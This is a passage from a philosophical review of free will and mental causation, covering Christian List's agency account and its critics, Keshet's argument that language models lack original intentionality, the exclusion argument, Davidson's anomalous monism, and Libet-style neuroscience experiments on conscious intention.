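The most common objection is that the openness is only ignorance. If her brain is in microstate 1, she is going to take the umbrella, and A seems to leave both futures open only because it omits some of the facts. List replies that determinism in psychology is by definition a relation between psychological states, so the critic has only repeated that the physical level is deterministic. List and Marcus Pivato also describe a hypothetical world with no lowest level, in which every even-numbered level is deterministic and every odd-numbered one isn't. Nobody could decide whether that world is "really" deterministic by looking at the bottom level.

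List is right that whether C can follow A depends on the system, not just on what anyone knows. But a tossed coin branches in the same way. Many combinations of speed and spin count as tossing a coin, and some lead to heads and others to tails, yet the coin doesn't choose. List accepts that free will takes more than branching, and distinguishes having several options from behaving at random. The toy model doesn't capture that distinction, so it can't show that people have options. It removes one reason for thinking that they don't, but the case that they do depends on what explaining behavior by beliefs and goals presupposes.

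*No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) raises a different objection, based on Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument. Nobody has any choice about what the world was like before there were people, or about the laws of nature. If determinism is true, the two together entail everything anyone does, so nobody has any choice about what they do. In the toy model, if the past and the laws put the woman's brain in microstate 1, only microstate 3 can follow. She could have left the umbrella only if her brain had been in microstate 2, which would have required a different past or different laws.

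List says van Inwagen makes a category mistake by mixing facts about physics with claims about what agents can do. *No Easy Compatibilism* replies that mental states depend on physical ones, so if we hold the physical past and the laws fixed, only one choice can follow. List therefore has to say, as many ordinary compatibilists do, that someone can be able to do a thing even though she would have done it only if the past had been different. That may well be true, but incompatibilists find it hard to accept, and distinguishing levels doesn't make it easier. Wright (2022) similarly argues in *Compatibilist Libertarianism* that List doesn't address the traditional problem. Sekatskaya (2024), in *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*, recommends admitting that the view is a form of compatibilism, which seems the best way to defend it.

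There is also a problem about luck. If A really could lead to either action, nothing in the woman's psychology settled that she would take the umbrella. List answers that she endorsed taking it, that she could have left it but didn't endorse leaving it equally, and that her intention made the difference to what she did. But her intention is not part of A, because in A she has not yet decided, so it is still unclear why she formed that intention and not the opposite one. If her reasons strongly favoured the umbrella, it is harder to see why the same reasons would ever lead her to leave it.

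List concedes that if our best theories showed that people's mental states always determine what they do, this would refute free will as List understands it. That concession fits badly with the claim that explaining people by their beliefs and goals presupposes that they have alternatives. If psychologists could always work out what people would do from what they believed and wanted, then on List's view their success would undermine the assumption on which their explanations rest. It is more natural to say that they would have shown how well beliefs and desires explain behaviour.

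### Do the options have to be open?

Suppose the forecast gives an 80 per cent chance of rain, carrying an umbrella all day reduces the woman's comfort by 1 unit, and getting soaked reduces it by 10. Leaving the umbrella at home would then reduce her comfort by 0.8 × 10 = 8 units on average, so she takes it. This model explains her choice by comparing the two options, so it has to include leaving the umbrella. But the calculation is the same whether or not the state of her neurons already rules out that option, because the comparison requires only a fact about what would happen if she left it.

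The philosopher Gideon Rosen has asked whether the agent in such models must actually have her options or only believe she has them. List replies that economists separate the options people have from the ones they notice. A shopper may overlook a brand of soap on the shelf in front of her. List adds that if options were only imagined, people would be systematically mistaken whenever they deliberated.

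The soap example is a good reason to think that a shopper's options don't depend only on what she believes. But the soap is available in the sense that she would get it if she reached for it, whereas a sold-out brand is unavailable even if she thinks otherwise. This conditional sense is enough to draw the economist's distinction, and it is compatible with determinism at every level. List rejects it as too weak for free will. Even if he is right, explaining what the shopper bought doesn't seem to need anything stronger.

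Some explanations of what a person does don't require that the person could have done otherwise. In the seventeenth century, John Locke imagined a man who is carried into a room while asleep and locked in. The man wakes to find himself with a person he has longed to talk to, and he stays because he enjoys the company, although he couldn't leave if he tried.

Dennett's favourite case is Martin Luther, who refused to renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church and allegedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Dennett thought we should count this as a free act even if Luther couldn't have done anything else, because Luther was its author. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was unwilling to do. List and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Two intuitions about free will*, ask more generally how an agent can endorse one course of action while others remain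 possible.

List's reading of Luther is at least as natural as Dennett's, since people often say "I can't" when they mean they won't. But on both readings, Luther refused because of what he believed about the Church. Historians could keep that explanation even if they proved that Dennett was right and Luther had no alternative. So explaining people by their beliefs may presuppose options in the conditional sense, which an input-output brain can have, but it doesn't seem to presuppose them in the strong sense that determinism threatens.

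### Thermostats and chess computers

If a system had real options whenever its behavior could be explained in terms of goals, even a thermostat would have them. List avoids this conclusion by attributing choice to a system only when an explanation in terms of choice is clearly better than one without it. Dennett can avoid counting the thermostat as a believer in much the same way.

List says the same about a chess computer. It considers the legal moves, scores each one and plays the best, which looks just like the decision model for the umbrella. But List says we could also describe it as a function that takes each position on the board to the next, without mentioning options or choices. This argument is less convincing than the one about the thermostat. There are far too many chess positions for anyone to write this function out, so in practice we would have to define it using the scores.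 List admits in a note that a function defined this way might still involve choosing.

The test also seems to make free will depend on how clever the explainers are. With a good enough neuroscience, someone could perhaps explain human beings without mentioning choice. List replies that a successful explanation is only evidence of a capacity, as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. On this view, the capacity itself doesn't depend on the observer. But the evidence could still disappear as neuroscience improves, so List accepts that the case for free will is provisional.

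### Does free will depend on intentionality instead?

List also accepts the converse of step 3, that free will requires intentional states. The physician and philosopher Raymond Tallis goes further and argues that intentionality is the source of human freedom.

In The New Atlantis' *How Can I Possibly Be Free?*, Tallis starts with a person seeing an object. Light travels from the object to her eye and causes activity in her brain. Her gaze, however, is directed back to the object, against the direction of causation, and stops there without going on to the earlier history of the light. She also sees that there is more to the object than its present appearance, and that she could look at it from other sides. Tallis thinks that this opens up a "Space of Possibility", which people share and enlarge through language and culture, and from which they can act on nature as if from outside. Tallis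 borrows John Stuart Mill's idea that we can't escape the laws of nature but can use one law to counteract another, as a parachutist uses air resistance against gravity.

Thomas Clark (2022), in *Jail Break*, accepts that we imagine possibilities and choose between them but denies that this takes us outside nature. The brain does the imagining, so someone could have imagined different possibilities only if her brain had been in a different state. Clark also argues that escaping from the causes of our choices would make us worse agents, because we want our character, evidence and priorities to settle what we do.

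Clark seems right on both points. The gaze is "directed" at the object in the sense that the experience is about it, which doesn't require anything to travel backwards. Tallis's claim, even if true, is only the converse of step 3.

Keshet also makes free will depend on intentionality, in an argument about language models with four premises:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
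2. Such an agent needs original intentionality and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither original intentionality nor the ability to regard their actions as their own.

Keshet concludes that holding language models morally responsible is a mistake. Keshet's first premise is fairly uncontroversial, since we blame someone who deliberately deceives a friend but not someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. The second is also plausible, because a person who intends to keep a promise can later recognise whether she has kept it, and can stand by it or disown it. The third defines free will as acting on one's own reasons, which a compatibilist can accept.

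Nearly all the disagreement is about the fourth premise. A language model takes a sequence of text fragments and computes probabilities for the next one, and a sampling procedure picks a fragment. Keshet argues that training teaches the model which words tend to follow which, not what they mean. Following the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, Keshet adds that symbols connected only to other symbols have no meaning of their own. Some models also process images, but Keshet cites studies in which they neglect the images and rely on the text. Keshet says that when "reasoning" models compare several candidate answers, they select by likelihood, consistency or an outside score, without recognising anything as a reason.

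If being a probabilistic input-output mapping were enough to rule out original intentionality, brains would lack it too. But Keshet doesn't object to physical systems as such, and argues that language models fail even the compatibilist's conditions because they don't respond to reasons or endorse what they produce. The argument therefore depends on the lack of meaning, reasons and ownership, not on the mapping alone.

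Keshet then needs independent evidence of what models lack. One example is that a model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, with no capacity to reconcile the two. But current models can often recognise such a conflict when a user points it out. Keshet could say that this only simulates judgement. If no behaviour could count as evidence of judgement, though, the case would rest on how models work inside, and listing the steps from input to output doesn't settle whether a model makes judgements, any more than it does for a brain. Keshet's account of training also leaves out that developers now commonly train models further by rewarding good answers that the models generate.

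List would decide the matter by asking whether a system's beliefs and goals explain it better than its algorithm does. List doesn't claim that any existing system has free will, but treats it as a real possibility. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, whom List cites, argue that an accurate internal picture of the world might help a model predict text, so training could produce beliefs as a by-product. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that language models had learned internal representations of where places are and when events happened. List also doesn't see a problem in many systems acting only when prompted, and compares them to a hibernating animal whose agency is dormant.

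Keshet answers that treating a system as if it had beliefs may help us predict it, but doesn't show that the beliefs mean anything to the system. List could reply that our best evidence for gravity is also its place in good explanations. They therefore disagree about whether a state could explain everything a belief explains and still mean nothing to the system that has it.

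## Why would anyone think the mind cannot act on the brain?

List's case for free will relies on the idea that beliefs and goals affect what people do. According to the argument from physical causes, they don't, because physical causes already suffice for everything the brain does. The worry that the mind has no way to act on the body is much older than neuroscience.

Descartes held that the soul thinks but takes up no space, and that the body takes up space but doesn't think. In May 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia wrote to ask him how such a soul could move the body. As far as she knew, things move because something pushes them, and how they move depends on the push and on the surface of whatever does the pushing. But a soul that takes up no space has no surface and can't touch anything.

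Descartes replied that we have a basic notion of the union of soul and body, which we can understand only through itself. Elisabeth, unconvinced, wrote back in June that she found it easier to think of the soul as material and extended than to accept that an immaterial thing could move a body. Kroedel suggests in *Mental Causation* that this may be one of the earliest arguments that the mind must be material because of its effects.

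Physicists no longer think that every cause has to push, so Elisabeth's objection is weaker than it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) describes a newer version that doesn't depend on pushing. In it, two exactly similar souls each move a different body. If the souls were billiard balls, their positions would explain why each one moves the thing it does. But souls have no position, and these two don't differ in any other way. A dualist could say that each soul has the power to move only one particular body, but this is like saying that a key can open one lock but not another exactly like it.

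Leibniz objected on the basis of physics. He took Descartes to mean that the soul changes only the direction of motion in the body, never its speed, as a rider guides a horse without adding to its strength. This was consistent with Descartes's physics, in which only the total of, roughly, mass times speed is conserved. But Leibniz held that momentum is conserved, and since momentum includes direction, a soul that redirected motion would break this law. He also held that what we now call kinetic energy is conserved, and concluded that a soul could not act on a body without "a complete derangement of the laws of Nature".

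Kroedel shows that the conservation of momentum and energy doesn't by itself rule out a soul acting on the brain. Suppose two tiny particles of equal mass collide head-on at equal speed. We would expect them to bounce straight back, but their total momentum and kinetic energy would be the same if they flew apart at right angles to their original path, at the same speed and in opposite directions. The two laws therefore don't determine which way the particles go, and a soul could in principle do so. Other physical principles may rule this out, but finding suitable ones is harder than it looks.

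### Causal closure

Most philosophers now reject souls and think that mental events are events in the brain. This makes Elisabeth's question easy to answer, since nobody finds it mysterious that a brain event can move a hand. But there is a second question, which Kroedel explains by comparing causing something to doing a job. Elisabeth asked whether the mind is qualified for the job. The second question is whether, even if it is qualified, there is any work left for it to do.

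This second worry starts from causal closure, the thesis that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. If we trace the causes of the woman's hand closing around the umbrella, we find muscles, nerves and light, and never need to mention anything nonphysical. Closure differs from determinism because it allows some physical events to have no cause, and a weaker version allows physical causes that only fix probabilities.

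The usual evidence for closure is that physicists and neurophysiologists have explained many kinds of events without having to add a distinct mental cause. This is a good inductive argument, but nobody has traced every cause of an ordinary human action. Some philosophers and scientists think that complex systems have new powers that their parts don't explain. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued that if closure conflicts with explanations that mention beliefs, we should give up closure, because we have more reason to trust the explanations. Still, nobody has found a neuron whose firing required a nonphysical cause.

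Closure doesn't by itself show that the mind does nothing, because an effect can have more than one sufficient cause. When two members of a firing squad hit the prisoner at the same moment, each shot is enough to kill him. The argument also needs a reason to think that the mind and the brain aren't both sufficient causes of the same effect.

### The exclusion argument

List and Menzies (2017), in *My brain made me do it*, set out an argument of this kind against free will in order to reject it. They think it lies behind much of the scepticism that neuroscientists express about free will. The neuroscientist Sam Harris, for example, wrote of choosing coffee over tea that "the choice was made for me by events in my brain". The argument has four premises:

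1. An action is free only if the agent's mental states cause it.
2. Any effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause occurring at the same time.
3. Mental states are not identical to physical states, but they supervene on them.
4. If an effect has a sufficient physical cause, nothing else that occurs at the same time causes it, except in cases of overdetermination.

Under premise 3, there can be no mental difference without a physical one, so a person's brain state guarantees her mental state. The two aren't identical, because different physical states could underlie the same mental state. An octopus can presumably be in pain, for instance, although its nervous system is very different from ours. Overdetermination, in premise 4, means that an effect has several independent causes, each sufficient to produce it, as with the firing squad.

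Suppose that the woman freely takes the umbrella. By premise 1, her belief and desire cause her to take it. Since her action has a cause, premise 2 implies that it also has a sufficient physical cause at that time, which is the state of her brain. By premise 3, her belief and desire depend on this brain state but are not the same thing as it. Because they depend on it, they are not independent of it in the way two shooters are independent of each other, so this is not overdetermination. Premise 4 then implies that her belief and desire don't cause her action, which contradicts what premise 1 implied. So she did not take the umbrella freely, and by the same argument, no one acts freely.

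Premises 2 to 4 imply that mental states never cause actions, without assuming anything about free will. Premise 1 adds only that free actions would need mental causes. Determinism and input-output systems don't appear in the argument.

A second version of the argument doesn't need causal closure. List and Menzies replace premise 2 with the claim that a cause must be sufficient for its effect. If the woman's mental state is sufficient for her taking the umbrella, then her brain state is too, because it guarantees that mental state. Premise 4 then rules out her mental state as a cause.

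The problem remains even if the causes of an action only make it probable. Suppose that a mental state *M* gives the woman a 0.9 probability of taking the umbrella (*E*), and that her brain state *N* guarantees *M*. If the finer details of *N* make no further difference, then Pr(*E* | *N*) = Pr(*E* | *N* and *M*) = Pr(*E* | *M*) = 0.9. Her brain state makes the action as likely as her mental state does, so we can still ask what her mental state adds.

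The premises are hard to give up. Someone who rejects premise 1 but still wants free actions to come from the agent has to say that the agent causes them through something other than mental states, which List and Menzies find mysterious. Rejecting premise 2 means accepting either nonphysical causes in the brain or events that have causes but no sufficient causes. Rejecting premise 3 by identifying mental states with brain states removes the problem, since there is then only one cause, but this is hard to reconcile with the octopus example. List and Menzies themselves reject premise 4 because they hold that a cause is what makes the difference to an effect.

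There is some reason to doubt premise 4 even before considering that reply, because the premise isn't specifically about minds. Many different arrangements of particles could make up a landslide, so the same reasoning suggests that landslides never block roads and only the particles do. Jaegwon Kim, who developed the modern exclusion argument, thought the important question was how mental states could have effects, not whether they do.

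### If beliefs do nothing, do they exist?

Someone who accepts that physical causes fully explain physical events can still believe in minds. Epiphenomenalists think that the brain produces mental states but that these states have no effect on anything physical. The Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to the whistle of a steam locomotive, which is sounded by the engine but does not help drive it.

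Epiphenomenalism is hard to accept because it implies that nobody has ever taken an aspirin because of a headache. Jerry Fodor wrote that if his wanting something doesn't cause him to reach for it, then practically everything he believes is false and "it's the end of the world". Epiphenomenalists also have trouble explaining how we know about our own minds, since a headache with no physical effects can't cause a person to say that her head hurts.

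Even so, it is consistent to hold, as epiphenomenalists do, that beliefs exist but the mind never acts on the brain. So step B of the argument from physical causes, that the mind never acts on the brain, doesn't by itself imply that there are no beliefs. The argument needs another premise, such as the Eleatic Principle, that to exist is to have causal powers. Many philosophers reject this principle because they think numbers exist but don't cause anything.

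Functionalists define a mental state by its typical causes and effects. The belief that it is raining would be, roughly, a state that rain brings about and that leads people who want to stay dry to take umbrellas. The neuroscientist who traced the signals from the woman's retina to her hand found such a state in her brain, which for a functionalist is evidence that she has the belief. If she had no such state, she wouldn't have the belief, which is why functionalism can seem to offer another route to the conclusion that there are no beliefs. The exclusion argument may still raise the question of whether being a belief has any effects beyond those of the neurons, but what the neurons do is the functionalist's reason for saying that she has one.

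### Davidson's physical events

Donald Davidson tried to make room for the mind in "Mental Events" (1970) without denying that physics covers everything that happens. He accepted three principles that seem to conflict:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, and the reverse.
2. Wherever one event causes another, a strict law covers them.
3. There are no strict laws by which we could predict or explain mental events.

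A strict law has no exceptions, though it may give only probabilities. Davidson accepted the third principle because we work out what people believe partly by assuming they are fairly rational, and physicists make no such assumption about particles.

Suppose that the woman's decision causes her hand to move. By the second principle, a strict law covers the two events. By the third, that law can't be about decisions, so it must be a physical law, and it can apply to her decision only if her decision is also a physical event. Davidson called this view anomalous monism. It is a form of monism because it holds that every mental event is physical, and "anomalous" means that there are no strict laws about the mental.

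Critics objected that mental events would then have effects only because of their physical properties. They often cite Fred Dretske's example of a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The sound may have a meaning, but the glass breaks because of acoustic properties such as pitch and loudness, and it would have broken even if the sound had meant something else. Similarly, the woman's decision might move her hand because of its electrical and chemical properties, and it would make no difference that it was a decision to take the umbrella.

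Davidson answered in 1993 that events cause other events however we describe them, and that "mental" and "physical" are ways of describing an event. On his view, asking whether a decision moved someone's hand because it was mental or because it was physical is like asking whether it did so because we described it in English or in German.

This reply doesn't seem to meet the objection. Nobody in the dispute denies that the decision moved her hand. But we also think her hand would not have moved if she had decided to leave the umbrella behind, and we want to know why that is true if physical laws are the only strict ones.

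### Neurons and meanings

The soprano example poses a particular problem for mental states that are about something. Neurons respond to electrical charge and to the chemicals that other neurons release, and nothing in a neuron detects what a thought is about. Even if the belief that it is raining is a state of the brain, its content could be as irrelevant to how the hand moves as the meaning of the soprano's word is to whether the glass breaks.

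The difficulty grows if content depends partly on things outside the head, as it does for Dretske and Millikan. Dretske compared the brain to a vending machine that accepts quarters. A coin is a quarter partly because of its history, since a United States mint must have made it. But the machine responds only to features of the coin itself, so a good enough counterfeit works just as well. Swampman, the accidental copy of Davidson, resembles a counterfeit. On theories that base content on history, his brain states aren't about anything, yet when it rains he would reach for an umbrella with the same movements as Davidson.

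History may still help to explain the behaviour in a different way. Engineers built the vending machine to accept objects with certain physical features because almost all such objects are quarters. Similarly, a brain state may have come to control whether a person takes an umbrella because, while she was learning, the state occurred when it was raining. If so, what the state is about helps to explain why her brain is wired as it is, but not why a particular neuron fired this morning.

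This is a real problem about how content could matter to behaviour, but it gives no reason to think that thoughts have no content. The comparison with the soprano works only because the word she sings does mean something. Concluding that beliefs aren't about anything requires another premise, such as the Eleatic Principle that whatever has no effects doesn't exist.

### One problem or two?

The worries about free will and mental causation look alike. In *Free Will and Mental Quausation*, Bernstein and Wilson (2016) argue that both are cases of a more general problem. A mental event belongs to a type, such as a pain, a belief about rain, or a free choice. The problem is whether and how such an event can have effects *as* an event of its type, when there are reasons to think that it is causally irrelevant. "Quausation", a word the philosopher Terence Horgan had used in 1989, combines "causation"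 with the Latin *qua*, meaning "as".

Philosophers ask whether it makes any difference that a pain hurts, that a belief is about rain, or that a choice is free. In each case something else seems to be enough to produce the effect, either the physical state of the brain or the past together with the laws of nature. Bernstein and Wilson find that philosophers have responded in parallel ways to the problems of mental causation and free will.

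| Response | About free will | About mental states |
|---|---|---|
| Deny that there is any such thing | hard determinism | eliminative physicalism |
| Keep it and look for a causal role for it | soft determinism | nonreductive physicalism |

Soft determinists are compatibilists who accept determinism. Nonreductive physicalists think mental states depend on physical states without being identical to them, and this is premise 3 of the exclusion argument. Eliminative physicalists deny that mental states such as beliefs exist. Bernstein and Wilson use the parallels to argue in a new way against hard determinism and to show that soft determinists whose views seem different share a strategy.

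The parallel does not mean that hard determinism leads to eliminative physicalism. The two views are similar answers to different questions, and someone can consistently deny free will while holding that beliefs exist and cause actions. If anything, the parallel counts against the argument from free will. Someone who finds it obvious that people have beliefs, and therefore distrusts the reasoning behind eliminative physicalism, has some reason to distrust similar reasoning about free will.

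The parallel also has limits. In the exclusion argument, the cause that competes with a mental state is a brain state that occurs at the same time. In the argument from determinism, it is the distant past, which may have its effects through the woman's own deliberation. Solving one problem therefore does not by itself solve the other.

### Libet's clock

Some scientists doubt that the mind acts on the brain because they think experiments show that conscious intentions arrive after the brain has begun to act. The psychologist Daniel Wegner drew on these experiments when he argued that the experience of conscious will is an illusion.

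In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) reported the best-known such experiment. Six college students watched a spot of light circle a small screen once every 2.56 seconds. After the first revolution, they flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it, then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow electrical build-up that precedes voluntary movements. This is hard to see in a single recording, so the researchers averaged 40 movements at a time. Recordings from one student were mostly too weak to use.

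| Event | Average time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, when students reported some planning | 1,025 milliseconds |
| Readiness potential begins, in most series without planning | 535 milliseconds |
| Students first notice wanting to move | 204 milliseconds |
| Students notice that they have moved | 86 milliseconds |

Even when people had not planned the act, the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge in most series. In five series with an especially late build-up, the gap was only 87 milliseconds. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin to initiate a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision.

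The students' reports weren't exact. On average they noticed having moved before their muscles were active, which can't be right, and they dated a faint pulse on the skin 47 milliseconds too early. Errors this small would still leave most of the gap. A bigger problem is that the researchers stored a recording only when a muscle became active. They therefore couldn't tell how often a similar build-up occurs without movement, and so whether the build-up is a decision at all. The averages also can't show that every movement followed the same pattern.

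Libet didn't deny free will. He thought a person could still consciously veto an action that had begun unconsciously, as *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* explains. *There Is No Free Won't* (Filevich, Kühn and Haggard, 2013) tested decisions to hold back. Thirteen people chose either to press a key quickly when a cue appeared or to delay briefly, and brain activity before the cue predicted which they would do. This is a problem for anyone who hoped that a veto would have no causes in the brain, but not for a compatibilist, who expects decisions to hold back to have causes like any others.

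### Predicting choices

Libet's recordings concerned when people moved. *Unconscious Determinants of Free Decisions in the Human Brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) reports a test of whether brain activity also reveals *which* of two actions people will choose. People in a brain scanner watched a stream of letters, pressed a left or a right button whenever they liked, and then indicated which letter had been on the screen when they decided. Patterns of activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, and in the parietal cortex predicted the choice up to 7 seconds ahead. Because the scanner measures blood flow, which lags behind the activity of neurons, the researchers estimated the lead at up to 10 seconds. According to the British Psychological Society, activity in a movement area predicted the timing up to 5 seconds ahead.

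The predictions came ten seconds early but were right only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A slight leaning towards one button could explain this accuracy. Someone who had just pressed left several times might already be inclined to press right without having decided to. John-Dylan Haynes, the senior researcher, told the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft that the study did not finally rule out free will, and that the researchers didn't know where the final decision was made or whether it could still be reversed.

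Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, predicted decisions much more accurately by recording from inside the brain. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in 12 people with epilepsy as part of their treatment. The researchers recorded 1,019 neurons while the patients moved a finger at moments of their own choosing. More and more neurons changed their firing during the 1.5 seconds or so before the reported decision. Using 256 neurons in one movement area, the researchers could predict a decision with over 80 per cent accuracy 700 milliseconds before the patients reported making it.

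This shows that the early activity is not just an artefact of scalp electrodes, but it still relies on people's reports of when they decided. It also leaves open whether the activity is a decision that the person learns about later or a process that leads up to one.

### Is the build-up a decision?

In *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) proposed that much of the build-up of brain activity before a self-initiated movement is random fluctuation. In their model, activity *x* changes at each small time step Δ*t* by (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* plus noise. The constant *I* is a weak push towards moving that comes from the instruction to move at some point, and *k* is a leak that keeps the activity from growing without limit. The person moves when *x* crosses a threshold. The push is too weak to determine the timing, so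 it depends largely on the noise.

Noise could produce a smooth build-up. Suppose someone records the level of a river that goes up and down at random, picks out the moments when it first passes the flood mark, and averages the hours before them. The average will show the water rising towards each flood, even though nothing was preparing one. Brain recordings lined up with the start of a movement select moments in the same way.

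Schurger and colleagues first fitted the model to how long people waited before moving. With the same values, the model then reproduced the shape of the early readiness potential, accounting for 96 per cent of its variation. They also added clicks to Libet's task at unpredictable times, and people had to press the button as fast as they could when they heard one. The fastest responses tended to follow a higher build-up of activity in the half-second before the click. People couldn't have been preparing for a click they couldn't predict, so the natural explanation is that the activity happened to be near the threshold already.

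On this account, the brain commits to moving when the activity crosses the threshold, roughly 150 milliseconds before the movement. The people in this experiment reported that their urge came 152 milliseconds before the movement on average, so the conscious intention might not be late.

Noise is probably not the whole explanation. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) asked people to wait for a target on a screen. They compared trials in which people could skip the wait whenever they wanted with trials in which they skipped it on instruction. Brain recordings became more alike from trial to trial before the self-initiated skips, which suggests a consistent process of preparation. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* reports that activity across the cortex predicted when mice would pull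 a lever for water, often 3 to 5 seconds ahead, and that this activity had structure beyond random noise.

### Choices that matter

Flexing a wrist for no reason is an odd example of free will. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared such arbitrary choices with choices that had consequences. People chose between pairs of charities. In some trials, their choice affected which charity might receive $1,000. In others, both would benefit equally whatever they chose. The usual readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but not before the meaningful ones.

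This is strong evidence against treating the readiness potential as a general sign of an unconscious decision in the brain. It doesn't show that conscious thought caused the meaningful choices, since other, unmeasured brain activity may have come first. But anyone who generalises from Libet's wrist movements to decisions about money, work or marriage now needs separate evidence.

Recent work has mostly continued in this direction. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, used probes during a waiting task to find out when people were aware of preparing to move, and concluded that the early readiness potential does not reflect that awareness. *Action fluency and conscious intention* points out that voluntary actions tend to have several features, such as being conscious, spontaneous, free of an outside trigger and responsive to reasons, and that most experiments study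 only one. In Libet's experiment, the students moved their wrists spontaneously but had no reason to move at one moment rather than another.

Some researchers still read the older results as evidence against free will. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* cites both Libet and the scanner study as such evidence, while acknowledging doubts about the readiness potential. The philosopher Alfred Mele has long argued that the experiments don't support this conclusion. In Feltz, Missal and Sims's *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience* (2020), he finds that the newer studies don't save two of the main arguments for it. László Bernáth adds in the same book that the experiments could count against libertarians who treat all decisions alike, but not against those who limit freedom to kinds of decision that nobody has yet tested.

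Even if further experiments confirmed Libet's reading and showed that every conscious intention comes after the brain has started to act, the students' urges would still be urges to flex a wrist, just as a newspaper story is about a fire even though it appears the next day. The researchers rely on this, because their only evidence of when an urge occurred is the student's report. If that report weren't about an urge to move, they would have nothing to compare with the readiness potential.

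The students had also formed another intention before any of the recorded movements, when they listened to the instructions and agreed to flex a wrist from time to time. *The performance of mind* argues that this earlier decision was conscious, and that only the awareness of exactly when the movement would start came late. The earlier intention was about a movement that hadn't happened yet, and without it the students would probably have sat still.

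## How do compatibilists give the mind a causal role?

Compatibilists about free will think it is compatible with determinism, but philosophers of mind also use the word for people who think one action can have both a sufficient physical cause and a mental cause. Weslake (2024) uses it this way in *Exclusion Excluded*.

Most compatibilists about free will think that free actions come from the agent's own reasons, so they first need to answer the exclusion argument. According to this argument, if an action has a sufficient physical cause, a separate mental state plays no part in causing it.

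### Beliefs as brain states

The simplest reply is that the mental cause and the physical cause are the same. If the woman's belief that it is raining is a state of her neurons, then when that state moves her hand, her belief moves her hand. Similarly, any speech Cicero gave was a speech Tully gave, because they were the same person.

Octopus pain poses a difficulty because it seems to be *realised* by a different kind of neural state from ours. A physical state realises a mental state in a creature if, for that creature, having the mental state amounts to being in the physical state. Jaegwon Kim and David Lewis replied that "pain" covers several properties, so pain-in-humans is one kind of state and pain-in-octopuses is another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a drawback of this reply is that pain is no longer a single natural kind.

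That drawback seems more serious for beliefs. Two neighbours take umbrellas because both believe that it is raining. If their brains store this belief in different ways, Kim's reply seems to leave no shared belief to explain why they both did so. Kim recognised this danger. Moore, in *Mental Causation, Autonomy and Action Theory*, quotes his worry that reduced mental causation "all but banishes the very mentality it was out to save".

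John Heil and David Robb argue that this woman's pain is this particular condition of her neurons, while "pain" names a type that also includes the octopus's quite different condition. Critics answer that we can still ask whether the condition moves her hand because it is a pain or because it is a neural condition, just as we can ask whether the soprano's note broke the glass because of its meaning or its pitch.

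Still, the identity theory helps with a problem for functionalists. They hold that believing it is raining just means being in a state that makes people who want to stay dry take umbrellas. Saying that the belief made someone take an umbrella then sounds as empty as saying that a sleeping pill works because it has the power to cause sleep. Donald Davidson pointed out that "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is uninformative but true, and that we can usually describe the cause in some other way, for example as the lighting of a match. An identity theorist can also describe the belief in terms of neurons, but a functionalist who thinks the belief is nothing more than its causal role has no other description of it.

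### Red and scarlet

In "Mental Causation" (1992), Stephen Yablo compared a mental state to the color red and its brain state to scarlet. Scarlet is one of many shades of red, so anything scarlet must also be red. Yablo imagined a pigeon, Sophie, trained to peck only at red things. She pecks at a scarlet triangle. "Because it was red" explains this better than "because it was scarlet", since she would have pecked at a crimson triangle too. Yet the exclusion principle implies that the triangle's being red had no effect, because its being scarlet was sufficient to make her peck.

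Yablo concluded that red and scarlet don't compete as causes, and that a cause should be proportional to its effect. It should include enough to bring about the effect without much detail that makes no difference. The exact state of the woman's neurons includes a great deal of such detail.

A whole and its part can also both cause the same effect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gus steps on Lilian's toe. His foot hurts her and so does Gus, and it would be odd to say that Gus didn't hurt her because his foot did. Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson have developed this idea into an account of the mind, on which the causal powers of a mental state are some of the powers of the brain state that realises it. When the brain state moves the hand, it does so partly through powers that the belief also has.

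Critics doubt that brain states are related to beliefs as shades are to colours. Scarlet and crimson are both red and differ in colour, whereas two brain states that realise the same belief may differ only in that one involves a few more cells, which has nothing to do with believing. The objection is fair, but the pigeon example still counts against the exclusion principle, because a sufficient cause did not rule out a less specific one. Someone could defend the principle by saying that red isn't really separate from scarlet, but a physicalist can then say the same about a belief and the brain state that guarantees it.

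### Causes that make the difference

For List and Menzies, who reject the exclusion principle, *C* causes *E* if two conditionals are true:

- The positive conditional: if *C* occurred, *E* would occur.
- The negative conditional: if *C* did not occur, *E* would not occur.

A sufficient condition can fail this test. A man who takes a contraceptive pill will not become pregnant, but he wouldn't have become pregnant without it either.

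Their main example is a flask that breaks because the water in it is boiling. The exact motion of every molecule at that moment is sufficient for the break. But if a few molecules had moved slightly differently, the water would still have boiled and the flask would still have broken, so the negative conditional is false of the exact motions. Both conditionals are true of the boiling, because the flask would break if the water boiled and stay intact if it didn't. So the boiling caused the break, and the exact motions did not.

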